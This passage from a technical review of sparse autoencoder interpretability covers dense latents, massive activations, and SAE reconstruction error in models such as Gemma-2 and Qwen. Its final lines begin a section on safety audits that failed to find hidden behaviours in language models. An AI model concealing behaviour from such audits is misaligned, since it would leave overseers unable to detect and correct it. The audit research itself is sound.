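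The dense subspace also changes with depth. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers and found three groups. Layers 0 to 4 share much of one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share much of another, and the last few layers differ from both. The subspaces of randomly chosen non-dense latents showed no such grouping and were almost perpendicular from one layer to the next. The fraction of latents that are dense stays nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers, where the alphabet and nullspace latents appear.

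### Directions that change meaning with the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and their partners often replace them when the subject changes. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from passages about the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register in a computer, whose content depends on the task. The model would use it to track which idea in the current text is active, and neither side would have a fixed meaning.

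Sun and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Gemma-2-2B first read at least 400 tokens of a document, and they collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active. The model then continued the document three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. To steer it, they removed the activation's component along the pair's directions, then added that latent's direction at twice its strength earlier in the document. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

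The success rate counts only cases in which steering changed the verdict, because the unsteered continuation may already favour one latent. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of these changes went in the intended direction. If steering had no effect, about half would. The analysis included pairs with at least 40 changes, and with 40 independent changes, chance would produce a success rate of 75% or more in only about 1 in 900 pairs. These directions therefore very probably influence what the model writes about.

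Sun and colleagues then replaced the phrases from the same document with phrases that had activated the latents in other documents. For the eleven pairs with the highest success rates, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Descriptions of the latents also became vaguer. Gemini described one latent with answers such as a particular band or trauma in children when the examples came from a single document, but with answers such as a reference to a specific concept by name when they came from several.

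The rise in unclear verdicts is weaker evidence for the register idea than it looks, because a continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other phrases from that article more than phrases from unrelated documents, whatever the latent represents. The latents could instead have a fixed but very abstract meaning, such as background information on one side and current events on the other. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Presenting the same two ideas in a different order or setting would be a more decisive test. The ideas might swap sides if the latents are registers, but each should stay on the same side if the latents have a fixed meaning.

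If the register idea is right, no single label can describe such a latent, however many examples a researcher collects, because the direction stands for different things in different documents.

### Directions that control confidence

The clearest evidence that a model uses a dense direction comes from some of the nullspace latents. After its last layer, Gemma-2-2B first normalises the residual stream vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its coordinates. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on these scores, and together they form an approximate nullspace of the unembedding.

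A component in the nullspace can still affect the predictions through the normalisation, which divides a longer vector by a larger number. Suppose the part of the residual stream that affects the scores has length 3 and, with nothing in the nullspace, gives one token a lead of 2 over the only other candidate. The model then predicts the leading token with a probability of 88%. Adding a nullspace component of length 4 raises the total length from 3 to 5, so the division shrinks the part that affects the scores to three fifths of its former size. The lead falls to 1.2 and the probability to 77%. The same token is still the most likely, but the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, rises from 0.53 to 0.78 bits.

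Sun and colleagues classed only about 0.4% of the latents in layer 25 as nullspace latents, but three quarters of these were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Reading the text that activates nullspace latents does little to explain them. The tokens they promote are mostly ones the model rarely saw in training.

To find out what these latents do, Sun and colleagues replaced the residual stream's value along each latent's direction with a constant taken from the SAE's decoder bias, and measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed. They did the same for 50 randomly chosen latents as a comparison. The intervention changed the entropy much more for some nullspace latents than for the random ones, and the effect was particularly large for one of them. The combined activity of this latent and its antipodal partner also correlated strongly with the model's entropy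 on ordinary text.

They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation scale frozen, so that RMSNorm divided by the same number as before the change. In the example above, removing the nullspace component would then leave the lead at 1.2 and the entropy at 0.78 bits. In Gemma-2-2B, freezing the scale greatly reduced the ablation's effect on entropy. Only the normalisation and the unembedding come after layer 25, so most of the effect must come from the normalisation, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

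Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them carry a signal connected with attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little content. No attention layer comes after layer 25, so a signal of this kind there would be left over from earlier processing. So a dense latent can reflect something the model computed without affecting what it does next.

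### Other models and other dictionaries

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they studied, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The last layer looks better understood, since the alphabet and nullspace classes cover about 60% of its dense latents if the two do not overlap, though this figure includes nullspace latents with no known function. The classification also rests on one small model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level for each layer.

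Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a dictionary of 30 million latents for a larger model, Claude Haiku. The dictionary belongs to a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers from their inputs instead of rebuilding an activation. Brian Chen and Joshua Batson inspected its ten densest latents and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concerned tokens or grammar, such as commas, line breaks and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. One resembled a dense latent from the earlier workshop paper, but the others had no clear counterpart there.

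Chen and Batson were surprised that a dictionary of this size had not split these latents into rarer ones, and took this as a sign that all ten have some interpretable role. With only ten latents and informal interpretations, the evidence is suggestive at best. They found no antipodal pairs. The two latents with the most opposed meanings, for places where a sentence might end and places where it probably won't, had a cosine similarity of only $-0.14$. This doesn't contradict the results for SAEs, because a transcoder describes computations, and the two sides of a line in the residual stream can lead to quite different ones.

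*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a comparison of hundreds of SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents. It defines a latent's dominance as its share of the sum of all latent values on a token. The ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of this sum in the median SAE and for over 30% in some. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret than the others and more often had near-duplicates in the same SAE. Sun and colleagues found no near-duplicates in the SAEs they examined, so redundancy may depend on how the SAE was trained.

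Smith and colleagues likewise found that latents became harder to interpret as their density rose. Both results rely on description scores like those Heap and colleagues used. A latent that controls confidence would probably score badly, because its activity depends on how uncertain the model is and not on a recognisable kind of word. Low scores are therefore a poor reason to dismiss dense latents as noise, but they do show that standard labelling tools work worst on the latents that are active most often.

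Newer public SAEs are poorly suited to repeating the classification. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but trained them with an additional penalty on high-frequency latents. The penalty discourages dense latents whether or not the model has dense directions, so a shortage of them in these SAEs would be weak evidence about Gemma 3 itself. To see whether the six classes exist in Gemma 3, researchers would first have to train SAEs without the penalty.

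## How one dominant direction distorts SAE scores

When massive activations put most of a model's variance along the first principal component, an SAE that reconstructs this direction gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else badly. Massive activations also distort rankings of the most important latents, because SAEs trained from different random seeds use different latents to represent that direction.

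### Massive activations and attention sinks

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations and loosely defined them as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values at one layer for a short text qualified. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

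These values hardly depend on the text. Replacing them with their averages left the model's performance unchanged, but setting these four to zero cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. The model therefore seems to use them as constants.

Their main known use is in attention, the step in which a token collects information from earlier tokens. An attention head's weights on those tokens must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect can put most of its weight on an attention sink, a token that contributes little.

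Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks write them into the residual stream, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the early block adds approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

to each affected coordinate $k$, where $h$ is the block's normalised input and $s$ is a trigger direction. Squaring gives an enormous result only for the few tokens that align closely with $s$. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$ and differ only in the constant $\lambda_k$, so their values keep fixed ratios and lie on one line.

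The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text and moves it towards $s$. In each of the seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Normalisation then shrinks all the other values, so these tokens become nearly identical vectors that attention heads can use as a default.

Language models can work without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. Attention sinks remained almost as common, and predictions improved slightly. Other changes to the design work less well. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models that had a separate, protected channel for their answer, and massive activations reappeared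 inside that channel.

A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 3,000 along one direction and the rest have 0. The variance along this direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 3000^2 = 89{,}100$. If all other directions together have a variance of 3,000, PC1 accounts for 97% of the total.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a similar result for activations whose mean has not been subtracted. To test the cause, they stopped Llama 3 8B's first feed-forward block from writing to the first token. The activations no longer collapsed towards one direction, and the attention sinks disappeared.

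### The dominance factor

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each of ten models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-70B. PC1 carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these layers. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with up to 64 active per token. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random initial weights.

The squared error along PC1 and the squared error in all other directions add up to the total squared error. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

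$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ is the same ratio for everything outside PC1. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 so well that it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives the dominance factor:

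$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, is 99.888%, so the factor $1/(1-w_1)$ is about 890. The total FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. Multiplying 0.00037 by 890 gives 0.33, which means the SAE leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
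|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 892 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.14 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.26 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.22 | 3.3 |

Judged by total FVU, the Qwen SAE is about 180 times better than the Gemma SAE. Outside PC1 it is worse.

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content", which suggests that PC1 carries none. This is roughly true of Llama-3.1-8B. Fixing its PC1 value at the overall average raised its prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but using the average for each position in the text left the loss at 2.60. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the average for each position raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so its PC1 value depends on more than position. Even so, linear classifiers trained to recognise topic and sentiment did equally well with and without PC1 in all eight models tested.

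### Many exact ways to build one line

A TopK SAE can reconstruct a single direction exactly in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. Two latents with the directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

add up to $2\cos\theta\, v$, because their components along $u$ cancel. For any positive value $a$,

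$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

This works for every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and every choice of $u$. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are, so it does not favor one latent along $v$ over such a pair.

If $\theta = 60°$ and $a = 1000$, the directions are $0.5v \pm 0.87u$ and both latents have the value 1,000. An SAE trained with a different seed might use a direction $u'$, perpendicular to $u$, in place of $u$. Both SAEs then reconstruct $1000v$ perfectly, but each latent in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each latent in the other. Delisle and Tan use the name "tiles" for latents that split PC1 in this way.

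Researchers often measure a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the language model's prediction loss rises. Setting $d_+$ to zero in the example leaves $500v - 866u$. This removes half of the massive activation and introduces a value of $-866$ along $u$, where the activation was zero. Removing both tiles would cause no error along $u$.

Delisle and Tan tested which of the two effects causes the damage by removing only the part of each important latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 88 to 100% of the original damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the damage therefore comes from the broken cancellation, so a tile's importance score is weak evidence of what the language model uses.

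The trained SAEs each had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of their active latents. A few also had a latent pointing almost exactly along PC1, like the principal-component latents in Gemma Scope. These PC1 latents recurred in every run.

Tiles also use up active latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with PC1, leaving about one for everything else. On other tokens, one to three latents were aligned this way in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but 27 were in Qwen.

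Subtracting the mean before training may explain the Qwen figure. If 2% of tokens have a value of 15,000 along PC1 (roughly what the published Qwen figures imply) and the rest have 0, the mean is 300. Subtracting it gives the other 98% of tokens a value of $-300$, which the SAE must reconstruct each time unless its decoder bias absorbs it.

### Latents that change from run to run

SAE dictionaries also vary with the random seed for other reasons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a latent as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Many unshared latents in a smaller model were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses some interpretable latents.

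Training settings strongly affect how many latents recur across runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. About 64% of latents recurred in all three runs when 64 were active per token, but only 3% did when 256 were active. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports more consistent dictionaries when a search for the best code for each activation replaces the SAE's simple encoder.

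Agreement between SAE training runs is weak evidence of stability unless the runs start from different weights. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes one SAE design's reported stability to the runs sharing an initial dictionary.

The most detailed study of GPT-2 suggests that unstable latents are mostly unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. Together, these latents spanned much the same subspace in every run, so the initial weights mostly affected how the SAE divided that subspace among them.

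Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In the five worst-affected models, the average number of important latents without a match was between 43.5 and 48.

The two findings are compatible. Tiles are so few that they hardly affect an average over all unstable latents, and Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across whole dictionaries. PC1 was also probably less dominant in the other study, since its GPT-2 SAEs explained 89% of the variance, compared with 99.6% for Delisle and Tan's.

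The results also depend on how importance is measured. Setting a latent to zero is a drastic change. When Delisle and Tan kept the same SAE but replaced a latent's active values with other values it takes when active, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents were shared, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the first position out of the loss used for the ranking raised GPT-2's figure from 5.5% to 70%, so its original ranking mostly reflected damage at that one token.

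### Penalising large values or removing PC1

If tiling happens because TopK ignores the size of the values, penalising size should reduce it. In the example, the two tiles' values add up to 2,000, while a single latent along $v$ would need a value of only 1,000. More generally, the values in an exact reconstruction of $x$ add up to at least $\|x\|$, and reach this minimum only if every active latent points along $x$.

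Delisle and Tan added a penalty $\beta \sum_i z_i$ to the TopK loss on GPT-2. With $\beta = 0.3$, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. For SAEs with the ordinary L1 penalty, this share was at least 95% in all eight models tested.

The explanation is only partly right, however. The number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300, rather than their being replaced by a single latent along PC1. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred across seeds. The penalty also doesn't work reliably. In another GPT-2 experiment with different training settings, the same $\beta$ switched off almost every latent.

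The other remedy, called PC1 bypass, subtracts each activation's component along PC1, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back to the reconstruction, so the language model still receives its massive activations. For an existing SAE, an option that takes less compute is to leave out of the ranking any latents whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes fewer than 4% of active latents.

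| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, aligned latents excluded | Top 50 shared, bypass | Whole dictionary shared, standard / bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% | 47% / 44% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 90% | 92% | 63% / 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 66% / 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 95% | 99.5% | 48% / 61% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 92% | 94.5% | 58% / 61% |

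In all the affected models, bypass raised sharing among the top 50, from a range of 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen and by less than 5% in the others. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's activations with the reconstructions, prediction loss rose 44% less with bypass than without it.

A steering test suggests the corrected rankings are more useful. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and edited them to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With bypass, they worked in 7%, 37.5% and 2% of cases. In Gemma-2-2B, where the standard ranking was already reproducible, they worked about 64% of the time with either SAE.

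### How far the problem extends

The two Gemma-2 models have the least dominant PC1 of the ten models, and neither shows the inversion, in which the most important latents are less reproducible than the rest. Across all ten models, top-50 sharing falls as PC1's share of the variance rises (a correlation of $-0.93$). In Pythia-1.4B, the inversion disappears at the last layer, where PC1 carries only 11% of the variance.

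The problem is probably smaller for SAEs trained on long documents than these experiments suggest. Delisle and Tan cut off every text after 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common. When they tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of this length, PC1 carried 88% of the variance and the error outside PC1 was eight times the reported error. With contexts of 2,049 tokens, PC1 carried 33% of the variance and the error outside it was 1.5 times the reported error.

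Many public SAEs avoid the scoring problem through normalisation or filtering. The median ratio of FVU without PC1 to reported FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was 2.1 for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs tested, all from the 1-billion-parameter model. These checks covered only reconstruction, not whether the most important latents recur across seeds.

Removing PC1 also leaves most of the disagreement between seeds in place. The percentage of all latents in the dictionary shared between runs changed by only a few points in most models, and 32% to 56% of latents still had no match in another run.

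The bypass also leaves most of the reconstruction error in place. The standard SAEs left 12 to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and the bypass SAEs left 11 to 28%. Both did much better than principal component analysis, which left 21 to 64% even with the best 64 components selected for each token. Except in Qwen, massive activations hid the SAEs' error from the usual score but caused very little of it.

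## What is left in the reconstruction error

Larger dictionaries reduce an SAE's reconstruction error, but measurements on several language models suggest that part of this error barely changes with dictionary size. Possible causes include dense structure in the activations and errors the SAE introduces, and existing tests only partly separate the two.

### Errors that stop shrinking

Gao and colleagues measured how the error of SAEs trained on GPT-4 falls as the number of latents $n$ grows. A power law fitted the results much better once they added a constant. For SAEs with 32 active latents, their formula for the FVU works out at roughly

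$$1.5\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$$

With 16 million latents, this gives about 0.30, two thirds of which is the constant. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowers the constant only to about 0.18.

The constant term in the error was unexpected, because a large enough dictionary could reconstruct every activation exactly. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including pure noise. In their experiment on Gaussian data, the error kept falling, but very slowly. The sum of a fast-falling part and a slow-falling part looks much like a curve that levels off, so the error that appears constant may still be falling slowly.

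Engels, Smith and Tegmark found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B. For SAEs on layer 20 with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues report that study's fit as $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. The fitted share of unexplained variance falls from 0.31 at 16,000 latents to 0.22 at a million. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left a similar share of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Shi and colleagues warn that the constant term, 0.186, is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes tested and does not prove that any error is irreducible.

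### Splitting the error

Engels and colleagues use their sparse-plus-dense model of activations to divide up the error. Suppose an SAE learns the $m$ most common features, but gets their directions and values slightly wrong, using $\hat y_i$ and $\hat w_i$ in place of $y_i$ and $w_i$. Its error then has three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

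A larger dictionary reduces the error from missing features. The error from the dense part of the representation remains, and the error the autoencoder introduces may remain too, because each active latent can be slightly wrong regardless of the dictionary's size.

Nobody can observe these parts separately in a real model, so Engels and colleagues split the error by how well a linear map can predict it. They find the matrix $B$ that makes $Bx$ as close as possible to the error $x - \hat{x}$ (leaving out a constant offset), and define

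$$\mathrm{LinearError}(x) = Bx, \qquad \mathrm{NonlinearError}(x) = x - \hat{x} - Bx$$

The nonlinear error's share of the total variance is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x} - Bx\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

If a direction is perpendicular to every direction an SAE has learned, the SAE's error along it equals the activation's value there. A linear map can compute this value exactly, whether it belongs to a rare feature or a dense one. A linear map predicts the encoder's mistakes badly, because they depend on thresholds and on which latents are selected as active. Engels and colleagues therefore expect missing features and the dense term to be mostly in the linear error, and introduced error to be mostly in the nonlinear error.

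### How predictable the error is

They applied this split to 329 public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations at the start cannot explain the results. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error vector, and it predicted more when the dictionary was smaller or fewer latents were active. Shi and colleagues point out that these percentages are averages over coordinates. If a map predicts one coordinate perfectly and another not at all, the average is 50%, even if the first carries 99% of the error's variance.

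The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A single linear function of the activation predicted 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. This can happen when the error is a sum of sparse features. Suppose two perpendicular features are each either off or on, with values 3 and 4. The possible activations are $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(3,4)$, with squared lengths 0, 9, 16 and 25. The dot product of each activation with $(3,4)$ equals its squared length. No linear function works for a dense variable spread symmetrically around zero, because values such as 2 and $-2$ have the same square. The result suggests that much of the error consists of sparse features that the SAE has not learned. The squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict, so that part probably contains fewer such features.

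Larger and smaller SAEs reconstructed the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, increasing the number of latents at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error consisted of missing features, it should have shrunk as larger SAEs learned them. In other layers it did shrink somewhat. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the fitted floor for the total error lies above the nonlinear error, and Engels and colleagues take the gap as an estimate of the dense term.

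One test of the method used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations with known features. Adding noise to the activations raised the estimate of the dense term (a correlation of 0.98), and adding noise to the SAE's output raised the estimate of the introduced error (0.90). But the method failed on sums of random vectors, where the supposedly constant nonlinear part changed with the number of missing features even without noise. The estimates therefore depend on the assumption that the missing features resemble the learned ones.

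### Dense codes can cause nonlinear error too

The split also assumes that an SAE learns nothing of the dense term. If the SAE learns part of it, much of the error can be nonlinear. In the earlier example of 50 independent normal variables, an SAE with ten active latents keeps only the ten variables largest in magnitude. If the SAE loses a share $u$ of the variance, the best linear prediction of the error in $x_i$ is $u x_i$, which accounts for only a share $u$ of the error variance. With ten active latents, the SAE loses 35% of the variance, so 65% of the error is nonlinear. With 25, it loses only 7% of the variance, but 93% of the error is nonlinear.

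A dense code therefore causes linear error when it is entirely absent from the dictionary, and mainly nonlinear error when the dictionary covers it but the sparsity budget allows too few active latents to reconstruct it fully. This nonlinear error would hardly change with dictionary size, because extra latents help so little on Gaussian data, but it would fall as L0 rises, from 23% of the code's variance with ten active latents to 7% with 25. Engels and colleagues observed both trends. In their model this would count as introduced error, even though the SAE is doing as well as its budget allows. Nonlinear error that stays flat as the dictionary grows is thus good evidence against missing features but weak evidence against dense structure.

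### Rival explanations

Rare features that the dictionary has not yet learned probably account for much of the linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text than general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B did, and less of that error was linearly predictable. A dictionary trained on one subject has room for features that a general one leaves out.

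Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error, which were about equal in size. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and descriptions of the latents were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. One might expect a much wider gap if one part consisted mainly of ordinary features and the other of the SAE's own mistakes.

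Some of the error must come from weak encoders, which cannot match compressed sensing at recovering sparse features. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) trace this limit to the encoder's matrix. Its output varies in only as many dimensions as the activation has, which is too few to set all the latents correctly for every combination of features.

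Better encoding did not help much. Engels and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries and used gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for a better set of latents, while keeping the same number active on each token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. A better encoder could still help more if used during training, since these dictionaries were learned with the weak one.

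Features may also be curved. Shi and colleagues review evidence that some models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with $n$ latents in evenly spaced directions. If only the nearest latent is active, the SAE misses on average about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$ of the squared length, or 2.3% with 12 latents and 0.6% with 24. Almost all of this error is nonlinear, but it shrinks too quickly to explain a floor. For a curved surface with $D$ dimensions, the missed share falls roughly as $n^{-2/D}$. With $D = 50$, the exponent is $-0.04$, the same as Gao and colleagues measured on noise, so a curved feature with that many dimensions would be very hard to distinguish from a dense code by scaling alone.

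The nonlinear error seems unlikely to be mainly noise. The new SAE trained on it explained 41% of its variance. Unless very many latents were active, that is more than one would expect for noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions. The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the nonlinear error or the rest of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added.

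SAE reconstructions of the separate components that feed into layer 20 predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error at that layer. This may help researchers trace computations, but most of the nonlinear error remains unexplained.

### Whether the model is sensitive to the error

An early result suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so it does not come only from errors that build up across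 a text. Gurnee suggested, as one possible explanation, that the L1 penalty makes SAEs leave out dense features, or groups of features that often occur together.

Readers of the post soon questioned the comparison. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that later layers read, so a small random error may have very little effect. Engels and colleagues cite later experiments by Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee that replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. The gap disappeared in these experiments.

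SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful for their size. But they change predictions about as much as real differences between activations do, which is further evidence that they are not just noise that doesn't affect the model's output.

### Error nodes

Researchers use attribution graphs to trace how a model's latents influence one another and the output. They add an error node for each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct fully. On a given prompt, the graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes contain everything the latents miss.

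Shi and colleagues describe graphs that Samuel Marks and colleagues built for subject-verb agreement. About 100 latents in Pythia-70M explained most of the behaviour, but removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing the error nodes in the attention and feed-forward layers did less damage.

A project at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B with phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. Its report, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, measures how well a circuit of about 1,000 nodes reproduces the model's preference for the correct verb. The average score was 0.83, where 1 means full agreement, but prompts on which the model was unsure distorted this average. On prompts where the model was confident, the average was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half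 of these and failed almost completely on the rest. Removing the residual stream's error nodes destroyed the model's performance.

A reader suggested in the comments that this damage may occur simply because, without the error nodes, later layers receive activations unlike those in training. But copying error nodes from a sentence that needs the other verb form pushed the model towards that form, so the nodes carry information about the sentence. The researchers suspect that the nodes contain intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers. The same reader suggested that such steps might vary in several dimensions but have small values, so an SAE would need several latents to represent them and would gain very little accuracy. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

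The largest published measurement comes from Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who built attribution graphs for an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents. According to Shi and colleagues, 39% of the influence from the input to the output passed through at least one error node. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of latents, the share was 63%.

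Most of this improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate transcoders. At each step, the share of influence that didn't come from error nodes was almost the same, at 80% and 78%. If steps are independent, the probability that a path avoids error nodes is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ with the cross-layer transcoder and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ with the separate ones, close to the measured 61% and 37%.

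### Three quantities called dark matter

Researchers often call the unexplained part of a model "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues found three different quantities under that name:

| What is unexplained | Model | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
| Influence that passes through error nodes | 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts for which the graph gave no satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

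The similarity between 35% and 39% is a coincidence. The share of influence depends on path length as well as error size, and the share of prompts rests on the researchers' own judgment, which they call difficult to quantify precisely. A better dictionary could halve the unexplained variance without changing the other two figures, if the newly explained variance doesn't affect the outputs that researchers trace.

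## Whether safety audits miss dense computation

Auditors using SAEs have failed to find several hidden behaviours in language models. An audit could miss a dense component at several points, but most of the known misses have other plausible causes, such as misleading labels or prompts that never triggered the behaviour. None of the main published audits varied density while holding other factors fixed, so its contribution is still unknown.

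### Where a dense component can drop out

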